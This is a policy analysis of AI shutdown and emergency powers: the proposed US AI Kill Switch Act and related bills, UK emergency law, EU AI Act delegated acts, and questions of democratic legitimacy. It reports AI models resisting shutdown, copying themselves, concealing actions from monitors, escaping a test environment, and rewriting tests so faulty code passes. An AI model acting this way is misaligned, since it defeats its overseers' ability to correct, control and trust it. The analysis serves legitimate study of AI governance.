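The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

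- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

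The last category includes a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. The idea was already being discussed, and a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 also defined a loss-of-control scenario.

Lieu called the House bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for a model that has gone rogue (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the July hack, because the hack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment. It would have more trouble arguing that the bill covers an unreleased model, because the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others. This is a serious gap, because an escape from a laboratory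 is one of the most likely ways to lose control of a new model.

The trigger can also come too late, because the bill requires that an incident "has occurred" and the Secretary couldn't act on a credible warning of one. Nor would the bill have authorised the June order against Anthropic, since officials feared that people would misuse the models, not that the models would pursue goals of their own.

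In other cases the trigger is too easy to meet. Pursuing an unintended goal counts even if nobody is harmed. A coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes has arguably done that, and so has a customer-service bot that hides a mistake. A Secretary who disliked a company could probably find a covered incident in its records within a week. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection, but a court might not apply it for months. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

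### A hypothetical incident, step by step

Suppose the bill is law and a covered model working as an agent inside client companies starts hiding some of its actions from the software that monitors it, though nobody has been hurt.

1. **Day 0:** a client notices and tells the developer, which now has 15 days to report to Homeland Security.
2. **Day 15:** the developer reports on the last permitted day. The Secretary consults the other two officials, finds that the model concealed its actions, and orders the developer to suspend the agent service but not the ordinary chatbot.
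3. **Day 15, later:** the developer suspends the service, preserves the model's weights and records, warns its clients and confirms that it has complied. CISA has to verify this, and the Secretary has to report to Congress, though the bill gives no deadline for either.
4. **Day 17:** the developer believes that a faulty update to the monitoring software caused the gaps, and asks the Secretary to reconsider. The service stays off.
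5. **Day 22:** the Secretary's answer is due. The Secretary doesn't reply, which the bill treats as a refusal.
6. **Day 75:** the developer has its last chance to go to the D.C. Circuit.

The longest delay comes before the order, while officials wait to learn of the incident. OpenAI's agents were loose for four days in July, so a 15-day reporting window would still have been open when the episode ended. Officials can act sooner if a client or an intelligence agency tells them of an incident, but they can't count on being told.

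If the developer is right about the faulty update, the harm from the order depends on how quickly the developer can get it lifted. Using the invented figures from the earlier argument from speed, if officials would correct a mistaken order within seven days, the order is worth issuing when the chance of real danger is above about 1%. If correction would take 200 days, roughly as long as the D.C. Circuit took with Anthropic's supply-chain designation, the chance has to be above 25%.

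An expiry date would help more than a faster court. If the order lapsed after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with written reasons, inaction would end the shutdown instead of prolonging it. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger legislative majority for each renewal doesn't suit an order against one company, because hundreds of legislators would be voting on a single product while its competitors lobbied them. Congress could still make each renewal harder than the last by requiring the Secretary to show a judge stronger evidence each time.

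### The AI Incident Reporting Act

On June 25, four weeks before the AI Kill Switch Act, Moran introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It contains no shutdown power and would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, giving particular weight to the models' capabilities.

A developer would have seven days to report an incident, or less if serious harm was imminent or under way. Reportable events would include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. Developers would also have to report certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, even if no one had used them yet. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about a report of an imminent or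 continuing danger. Fines could reach $2 million a day.

This bill fits the July hack better. It exempts some behaviour that evaluators deliberately provoke, but it has no such exemption for hacking capabilities, and it also covers models that aren't on the market.

In general, the government couldn't use a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case against it. It could still use the information to respond to a danger, and could prove wrongdoing with other evidence. This compromise is sensible because a company that expects a report to lead to a fine has a reason to look less carefully for incidents. But the two bills might work against each other, because a company that reports under one could soon receive a shutdown order under the other.

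LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor and recorded its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This bill too will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

### Other proposals for stopping a model

On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Kennedy wants developers, rather than the government, to control the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked the request and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

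Other proposals would let the government block a model before its release. Dario Amodei called for such a power in June 2026. In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

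Anthropic then circulated its own draft. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the draft would let officials act before any incident. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

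The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders would take effect long before the rest of the bill. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the stronger bill.

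| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | If the model becomes uncontrollable | Fast-track attempt failed |
| Anthropic's draft | The government | Imminent risk of a very large disaster | Under revision |
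| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | If a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by refusing approval | Before release | Introduced in the Senate |

### Emergency and fast-track powers in the United Kingdom

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a general standby law. It lets the government make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and if existing law might be too slow or too weak to deal with it. The event can be one that is "about to occur", so ministers can act before anyone is harmed. The Act expressly covers disruption to energy supplies and communication systems, so a large AI-driven attack on either would probably qualify.

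The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property with or without compensation. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Parliament can also amend them. The regulations can't ban strikes, conscript people or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

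The British government didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed within days. They would be of limited use against an American model. Ministers could order British companies to block access to it, but they couldn't shut down servers in the United States.

In 2026 the government also moved to let ministers change online-safety rules on chatbots by secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an existing Act). Parliament can usually approve or reject such regulations but not amend them. Unlike an emergency power, this fast-track power doesn't require ministers to show that anything urgent has happened, and the changes don't expire after 30 days. It suits serious but continuous problems, such as chatbots that give children harmful advice. It also gives ministers a lasting power to rewrite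 rules that Parliament debated line by line.

### Arguments about shutdown orders

Some critics think that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would become a target. A CyberScoop article warns that Congress would be advertising American agents as "weak-by-design". It compares the mechanism to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit that access. A 2026 Washington Examiner article makes a more dramatic claim in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

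The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company and wouldn't give the government remote access. Any company that hosts a model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The danger would grow if the Secretary's rules pushed every developer towards the same mechanism, because attackers would then need to find only one flaw.

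The switch might also fail against the models for which it is most needed. AI systems have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation, which would cut off a rogue model's computing power (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). But chips already in use don't have this feature, and whoever controlled the authorisations would have great power over everyone else's computing. A better argument for the bill is that it makes interfering with shutdown a trigger in itself, so officials could act on early, clumsy attempts.

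Shutting down a model also stops the services that depend on it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. If hospitals or power companies rely on the model, a shutdown could do more harm than the incident that prompted it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The Secretary could also require companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or switch users to an earlier version. Partial shutdowns are practical. Axios describes a commercial product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. Even so, customers would bear their own losses from a mistaken order, and compensating them would give officials a reason to keep orders narrow.

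Nobody can recall a model whose developer has published its weights. People can run copies on their own machines, and an order to the developer won't stop those copies. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control". The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the problem by covering companies that host models, so a developer that only publishes weights may have no duties under it. The government could order a large cloud company to stop hosting a dangerous open model, which would make the model harder to use at scale. For the remaining copies, the government can intervene effectively only before publication, and the bill gives the Secretary no power to act then.

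## EU law: changing AI rules by delegated and implementing acts

The European Union has older equivalents of Britain's plan to let ministers rewrite chatbot rules. Its main AI law, the AI Act, came into force on August 1, 2024, more than three years after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, first had to agree on a text.

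Parliament and the Council let the Commission change parts of the AI Act that were likely to become outdated before they could pass another law. The European Commission (2025) gives two examples in an FAQ: the list of high-risk uses of AI and the computing threshold for the most powerful models. Most other changes need full legislation.

### The two kinds of act

A delegated act, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, amends or supplements a law. An implementing act, under Article 291, sets uniform conditions for applying a law, so that the 27 member states don't each set their own. If the law sets no date, the Commission decides when to adopt either kind of act, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

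Under Article 290, a delegated act can change only "non-essential elements" of a law. Parliament and the Council must settle the essential elements in the law itself and define the aims, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate.

The treaty doesn't define "essential". The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a decision involves a political choice between conflicting interests, especially one that affects fundamental rights. In 2012 it annulled EU rules on sea-border patrols because they let border guards stop and search ships, a power that only the legislators could grant.

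### What the Commission can change by delegated act

The first power concerns high-risk AI systems, whose makers have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use if it falls within one of those areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

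The Commission can't add a ninth area. It could probably add software that predicts which students will drop out, because education is one of the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot for lonely adults doesn't obviously fit any of them, so adding it would probably take a new law.

Article 6 exempts some listed systems, for example if they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare work for a person to finish. The Commission can add or change the conditions for exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless. It must delete a condition if the evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and the Commission cannot change that.

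The third power matters most for frontier models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. That much training would cost about $14 million at the chip speed and rental price used earlier to estimate the reach of the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

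Under *Article 51*, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

Without changing the threshold, the Commission can also designate a single model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations than the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission has to know enough about the model to justify the designation.

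### How Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act

The Commission holds most of these powers for five years from August 1, 2024, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can revoke a power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.

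Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. The act can take effect early only if both say they won't object.

To object to a delegated act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of the current 720). The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither can amend the act, so members who dislike one clause must accept or reject the whole act.

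Even so, this veto is stronger than the one Congress has over American agencies, because either Parliament or the Council can stop an act on its own, and the Commission can't overrule that decision.

### Implementing acts and the committee of member states

Parliament has much less control over implementing acts. Under Article 98, the Commission submits most drafts to a committee of officials from the 27 governments. If at least 15 countries with 65% of the population support a draft, the Commission adopts it. The same majority can block a draft, though the Commission can appeal to a more senior committee. If neither side has that majority, the Commission can usually go ahead. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to reconsider the draft.

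The Act originally provided for implementing acts on subjects that included:

- **The scientific panel:** the Commission sets the rules for the independent experts who can alert it to dangerous models.
- **Common specifications:** if the bodies that write technical standards don't deliver, the Commission can write requirements itself. The law then presumes that a company following them complies.
- **Codes of practice:** the Commission could approve a code that industry and outside experts had helped to write, and give it general validity across the EU.

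In July 2026 Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to approve codes through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. If it finds a code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it can impose common rules by implementing act.

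### The acts adopted so far

The Commission had adopted at least two implementing acts under the AI Act by December 2026. The first set up the scientific panel. The second governs how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their developers.

| Measure | Draft or proposal published | Adopted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (implementing act) | October 2024 | March 7, 2025 | Just under 5 months |
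| Evaluations and fines (implementing act) | March 12, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 130 days |
| Digital Omnibus (legislation) | November 19, 2025 | July 8, 2026 | 231 days |

The news service MLex reported that the Commission was already drafting the act on evaluations and fines in early December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*). The public had four weeks to comment on the draft, from March 12 to April 9, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The act took effect on August 10 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), eight days after the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

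It is unclear whether the Commission has also finished an implementing act on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, or adopted any delegated act under the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the act on evaluations, lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. They can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the testers do. A developer that receives preliminary findings against it gets at least 21 days to answer, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic says it had in June.

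But Article 5 of the same act lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. The only conditions are an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. The 21-day guarantee doesn't cover this step. The Commission wrote this emergency power with the approval of a committee of national officials.

It is debatable whether this belongs in an implementing act. The AI Act already lets the Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model, so the Commission can argue that it only settled when and how it may use that power. However, the two articles it relied on authorise "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a power to withhold a product before any proceedings seems closer to a political choice. Parliament and the Council put a similar power over online platforms in the Digital Services Act of 2022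 itself. They did much the same in the Digital Omnibus, which spells out how the Commission's AI Office can inspect and fine the makers of certain AI systems. A developer whose model the Commission blocked could ask the EU's courts to decide whether the implementing act exceeded what the AI Act authorises.

### How long it would take to raise the threshold

A delegated act raising the threshold would need no committee vote, but it would have to go through the objection period. Suppose that the Commission took as long to turn its draft into a final text as it did with the act on evaluations and fines:

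1. **Month 0:** the Commission publishes a draft and consults national experts.
2. **Month 1:** public comments close.
3. **A little after month 4:** the Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
4. **A little after month 7:** the objection period ends.
5. **Month 8:** the new threshold takes effect, 20 days after publication.

If Parliament and the Council both cleared the act immediately, it could take effect in month 5. If either extended the objection period, it would not take effect until month 11. Preparing the draft would add time in each case.

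The Digital Omnibus, which was full legislation, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the special procedure would have saved almost no time. Most EU laws take much longer than the Omnibus, which passed quickly because a deadline was approaching, but eight months is still slow for a change to one number.

### Why the threshold is still 10²⁵

The procedure explains only a small part of the delay. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief governments that September on updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported a revision.

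By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although dozens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). LexisNexis lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission gave a low priority to the criteria for designating individual models. The official text as of July 27, 2026 still has the original figure.

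More than sixteen months passed between the July 2025 report and December 2026, enough time to complete the eight-month procedure twice.

The Commission may have good reasons to hesitate, because it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so older models should stop qualifying as the most advanced ones improve, which favours a higher threshold. But gains in training efficiency favour a lower one. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶, the presumption would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, just as Biden's threshold would have. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but it would have to justify each designation.

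The choice of threshold is partly political, though it looks technical. A higher threshold spares smaller European developers some expensive duties, but it also leaves capable American models exempt from them unless the Commission acts.

### The Digital Omnibus and the limits of the fast procedure

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the standards that companies needed weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August, and the bodies missed both dates. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

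Article 97 doesn't list the Act's starting dates among the things the Commission can change, so it had to propose a law:

- **November 19, 2025:** the Commission published the Digital Omnibus.
- **May 7, 2026:** negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal (White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026)). They had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over the rules for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
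- **June 16 and 29, 2026:** Parliament and then the Council approved the text.
- **July 27, 2026:** the law came into force, six days before the original deadline.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

The Commission had proposed a more flexible arrangement, in which the rules would start to apply six or twelve months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the same two dates. Some governments questioned whether the Commission should have that discretion, according to *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. They were willing to let the Commission update a list or a number, but not decide when companies' main duties would begin.

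The Commission also can't add bans by delegated act. The Omnibus prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for systems that have adequate safeguards. The Commission hadn't proposed these bans; Parliament and the Council added them by amending the proposed law. They took effect on December 2, 2026.

Because the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act through full legislation, companies didn't know until days before the deadline whether they had to comply. Bertuzzi reported in January that the proposed delay was slowing their spending on compliance. The Commission considered a separate bill covering only the delay, in case the rest of the package stalled (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act delays could be separated out*).

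The Commission could arguably have written common specifications instead to replace the missing standards, and this would have needed only an implementing act. But it can use that power only if it doesn't expect the standards within a reasonable time, and writing detailed technical requirements for every kind of high-risk system would have been a huge task.

The postponement may not be long enough. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. If the rest are late again, the Commission will have to write specifications, propose another law or let the rules start without those standards.

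Critics disagreed about what the Omnibus achieved. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had mainly bought itself time. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a consumer-minded campaign group, warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. In the same article, the technology trade association CCIA complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated" threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could raise the threshold without the Omnibus, and had preferred to keep it separate from its wider reforms.

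Parliament and the Council also used the Omnibus to create new delegated powers. By August 2, 2027, for example, the Commission must specify where AI makers can skip a requirement because existing product-safety law gives equal protection. This could save companies much duplicated work, but it requires judging whether the two sets of protections are really equal.

### How much control the veto gives

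Companies have good reason to prefer this system to the American letters and orders. They know in advance which parts of the AI Act the Commission can change, and a delegated act normally gives them at least three months' notice. A new Commission can't cancel such an act on its first day, because amending or repealing it takes another delegated act or a law.

Parliament and the Council can also veto a delegated act, though they seldom do. In 2016 Parliament rejected one on information for small investors by 602 votes to 4. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear projects as environmentally sustainable, a decision on one of the most divisive questions in European energy policy. Parliament debated the act, and a motion to reject it failed by 278 votes to 328. Opponents could fairly say that the Commission had settled a political question in a technical measure,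 but Parliament did vote on it in public.

An obscure change to an AI annex would probably get less attention. If nobody organises a majority against it within the objection period, it becomes law without a vote. MEPs also depend on the Commission for much of the technical evidence. Parliament cannot veto implementing acts.

Parliament and the Council can't use their veto to make the Commission update the threshold sooner. They can reject a new threshold or revoke the Commission's power to set one, but they can't use that power themselves. They also generally can't pass a law until the Commission proposes one. The Omnibus gave them a chance to amend the threshold, but they didn't change it.

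A deadline in the law helps somewhat when the Commission is slow to act. An EU law on pesticides and similar products required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by December 13, 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A government that wanted to sue over the AI threshold would have a harder case, because Article 51 requires an update only "when necessary" and sets no date.

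## What governing AI by executive action costs democracy

The European Parliament can reject a delegated act in a public vote, but the procedure takes months. The US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models about a day after Amazon's warning, and no elected body had a say. Slower instruments tend to give the public more control, but an instrument can provide some parts of that control without the others.

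### Six tests of legitimacy

A rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. Six questions help to judge this:

- **Authorisation:** did elected representatives grant this power?
- **Public reasons:** did officials explain the decision where everyone could read it?
- **A hearing:** could the people affected put their case first?
- **Equal treatment:** does the same rule apply to everyone in the same position?
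- **Courts:** can an independent judge overturn the decision?
- **Elections:** can voters remove the people responsible?

The table applies these tests to three American measures. For the EU, it applies them to the procedure for delegated acts rather than to a particular act, because it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one under the AI Act.

| Test | 2023 reporting order | June 2026 letter | September 2026 accord | EU delegated act |
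|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Partly: a 1950 statute allows surveys but may not cover AI safety | Partly: a 2018 statute allows such letters but may not cover using a model | No: Congress never voted on it | Yes: Parliament and the Council grant the power and can veto each act |
| Public reasons | Yes: Biden published the order and its aims | No: the department didn't publish the letter | Partly: Trump posted one page of terms | Yes: the Commission publishes the act with its reasons |
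| A hearing | Partly: the public could comment on the permanent rule but not on the survey | No: officials telephoned Anthropic but held no hearing | Partly: the companies took part and the public didn't | Yes: national experts see a draft, and usually the public does too |
| Equal treatment | Partly: the thresholds were general, but the survey reached only known developers | No: it named one company and cited no published standard | No: it covers only the six companies that signed | Yes: it applies to everyone in a category |
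| Courts | Yes: a company could have sued, though none did | Partly: the statute rules out most challenges | No: it creates no legal duty to review | Yes: the EU's courts can annul it |
| Elections | Yes: voters chose a president who revoked it | Partly: an appointee signed it, under a president who can't run again | Partly: voters can't remove the executives who police themselves | Partly: voters elect Parliament but not the Commission |

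Simply counting the tests each measure passes would be misleading, because a measure needs more legitimacy the more it compels. The letter does almost as badly as the accord, but its failures matter more because it carried criminal penalties, whereas companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

The government can dispute the letter's score on equal treatment because Anthropic was not the only target. It also decided to restrict access to an OpenAI model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated the two companies alike.

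The accord may get some oversight. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). If the president picks them after consulting the industry, they will add scrutiny, but Congress will still not have consented to the accord.

### The argument for legislative consent

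The democratic case against governing AI by executive action has three premises:

1. Rules of great consequence need the consent of an elected legislature.
2. Executive action avoids that consent.
3. Speed does not make up for its absence.

A president represents the winning side, while the losing side also has seats in Congress, where it can question a bill and try to amend it in public. This answers the objection to the first premise that the whole country elects the president. The EU's rule that only legislators may settle "essential elements" and the American major questions doctrine rest on a similar idea. The premise applies only to consequential rules. A questionnaire for at most 15 companies hardly needs its own act of Congress, but a power to decide which models the public may use probably does.

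The second premise is true of some measures and false of others. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act to control sensitive technology going abroad, so it plainly consented to limits on chip exports. Consent to the June letter is much harder to find in the same statute, because Congress required a comment period before the department could use its power over emerging technologies.

On the third premise, the need for speed can justify acting before a legislature has time to vote, but it is a much weaker excuse for the letter's other failings. Lutnick could have published a page of reasons on the day he sent it, and an appeal to an independent official could have followed within days. Of the six tests, only authorisation and a full public hearing necessarily take a long time.

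### Inaction has victims too

Defenders of executive action can reply that Congress also makes a choice when it does nothing. If a hacked hospital loses its records because no one had the power to stop a model, its patients are as badly off as the victims of a bad order. Legislative inaction does poorly on the six tests too. A committee chair who never schedules a vote gives no reasons and hears no evidence, and no court can review the decision. In September 2026, one senator blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, and the other 99 never voted on it.

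This is a good argument against treating inaction as neutral, and it can justify a temporary order against a specific danger. But it doesn't show that a president may impose whatever Congress has failed to pass. Legislators who decline to regulate may also be protecting people, such as users who would lose a model to a mistaken order. Nor does the danger to possible victims justify secrecy, because publishing reasons rarely slows a shutdown.

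### Posner and Vermeule's reply

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think critics put too much faith in legislatures and courts. In their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that law does little to constrain a modern president, but elections and public opinion do a great deal.

Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, cites the historian Thomas Macaulay's view that England's Tudor monarchs faced weak legal checks but strong natural ones, because the nation would resist if they went too far. Vermeule describes today's president as similarly powerful in law but "enslaved to the opinion polls". He doubts that the decline of Congress will lead to tyranny, citing research by Adam Przeworski and colleagues that found no democracy had become authoritarian once average income exceeded about $6,000 in 1995 dollars.

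Posner and Vermeule also explain why a president with broad powers might restrain himself. Voters can't see everything the president knows, so a president with good motives has to prove them by doing things that a president with bad motives would be unwilling to do. He might disclose information, share power with opponents or set up independent bodies. A president who wanted the public to believe that an AI model was dangerous might let outside experts confirm it.

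Their fellow legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), makes several objections:

- A president with bad motives has little reason to accept limits, so the mechanism is weakest when the public most needs it.
- A president in a second term can't seek re-election.
- Voters know even less than Congress about what the executive is doing, and whistleblowers risk prosecution.
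- An election combines hundreds of issues into one choice, and voters judge presidents largely on the economy.
- Majorities sometimes support abuses, as they did when the government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

Huq also finds a tension in Posner and Vermeule's theory. They say that presidents need public trust partly to get money and new powers from Congress, but presidents wouldn't have to go to Congress for either if law didn't constrain them. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to plead for legislation, the same day that officials told congressional leaders the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority.

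Huq accepts that law often fails to restrain presidents, but he thinks law and politics work together and that neither restrains presidents well alone. Events in 2026 fit this view better than Posner and Vermeule's. The Supreme Court ended Trump's emergency tariffs, and a California court ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic. Both rulings took months, but neither depended on an election.

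Defenders of executive power also argue that Congress has given up so much power that nobody can reverse the trend. Ferejohn (2012), in *Blank Checks*, points out that this factual claim supports the moral one, since people have no duty to restore a balance they can't restore. But Congress could change most of the laws discussed here. For example, it could pass a few sentences of legislation requiring that is-informed letters give reasons and allow an appeal, although a president might veto them.

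### Whether the public restrains presidents

Posner and Vermeule's theory depends on the public caring how presidents use power, and there is good experimental evidence that the public does. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), by the political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski, reports three experiments on a representative sample of about 1,700 American adults. Respondents read about imaginary presidential candidates who wanted to legalise medical marijuana, cut corporate taxes or send troops to Eastern Europe. Some read that the candidate would work with Congress, others read that he would act without it, and a third group read nothing about the method.

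Planning to act alone rather than work through Congress cut a candidate's support by 12 percentage points on marijuana and 9 points on taxes. The 3-point drop on troops could be due to chance. Respondents didn't see candidates who planned to act alone as stronger leaders, and were at least 19 points less likely to think these candidates respected the rule of law.

Acting alone can lower a president's public approval even when the alternative is no policy change, which a defender of executive orders could say is the usual situation in AI policy. Reeves and Rogowski (2020), in *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action*, tested this with about 4,000 people in March 2018. In every scenario, Congress refused to pass what the president wanted, and the president either complained and left the policy unchanged or acted alone. On immigration,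 52% approved of how the president handled the issue after only complaining, and 43% after acting alone. Approval was also 6 points lower for acting alone on health care and 4 points lower on sanctions. Even people who agreed with the president's policy did not approve more when the president carried it out.

The two studies differ on who objects most. In the first, the backlash was strongest among people who shared the candidate's goal, perhaps because they wanted a law that would last. In the second, where no law was available, it was generally stronger among opponents of the policy. Both studies used fictional politicians without a party, and neither described a danger that would cause harm within days, so they are better evidence about standing rules than about emergency shutdowns.

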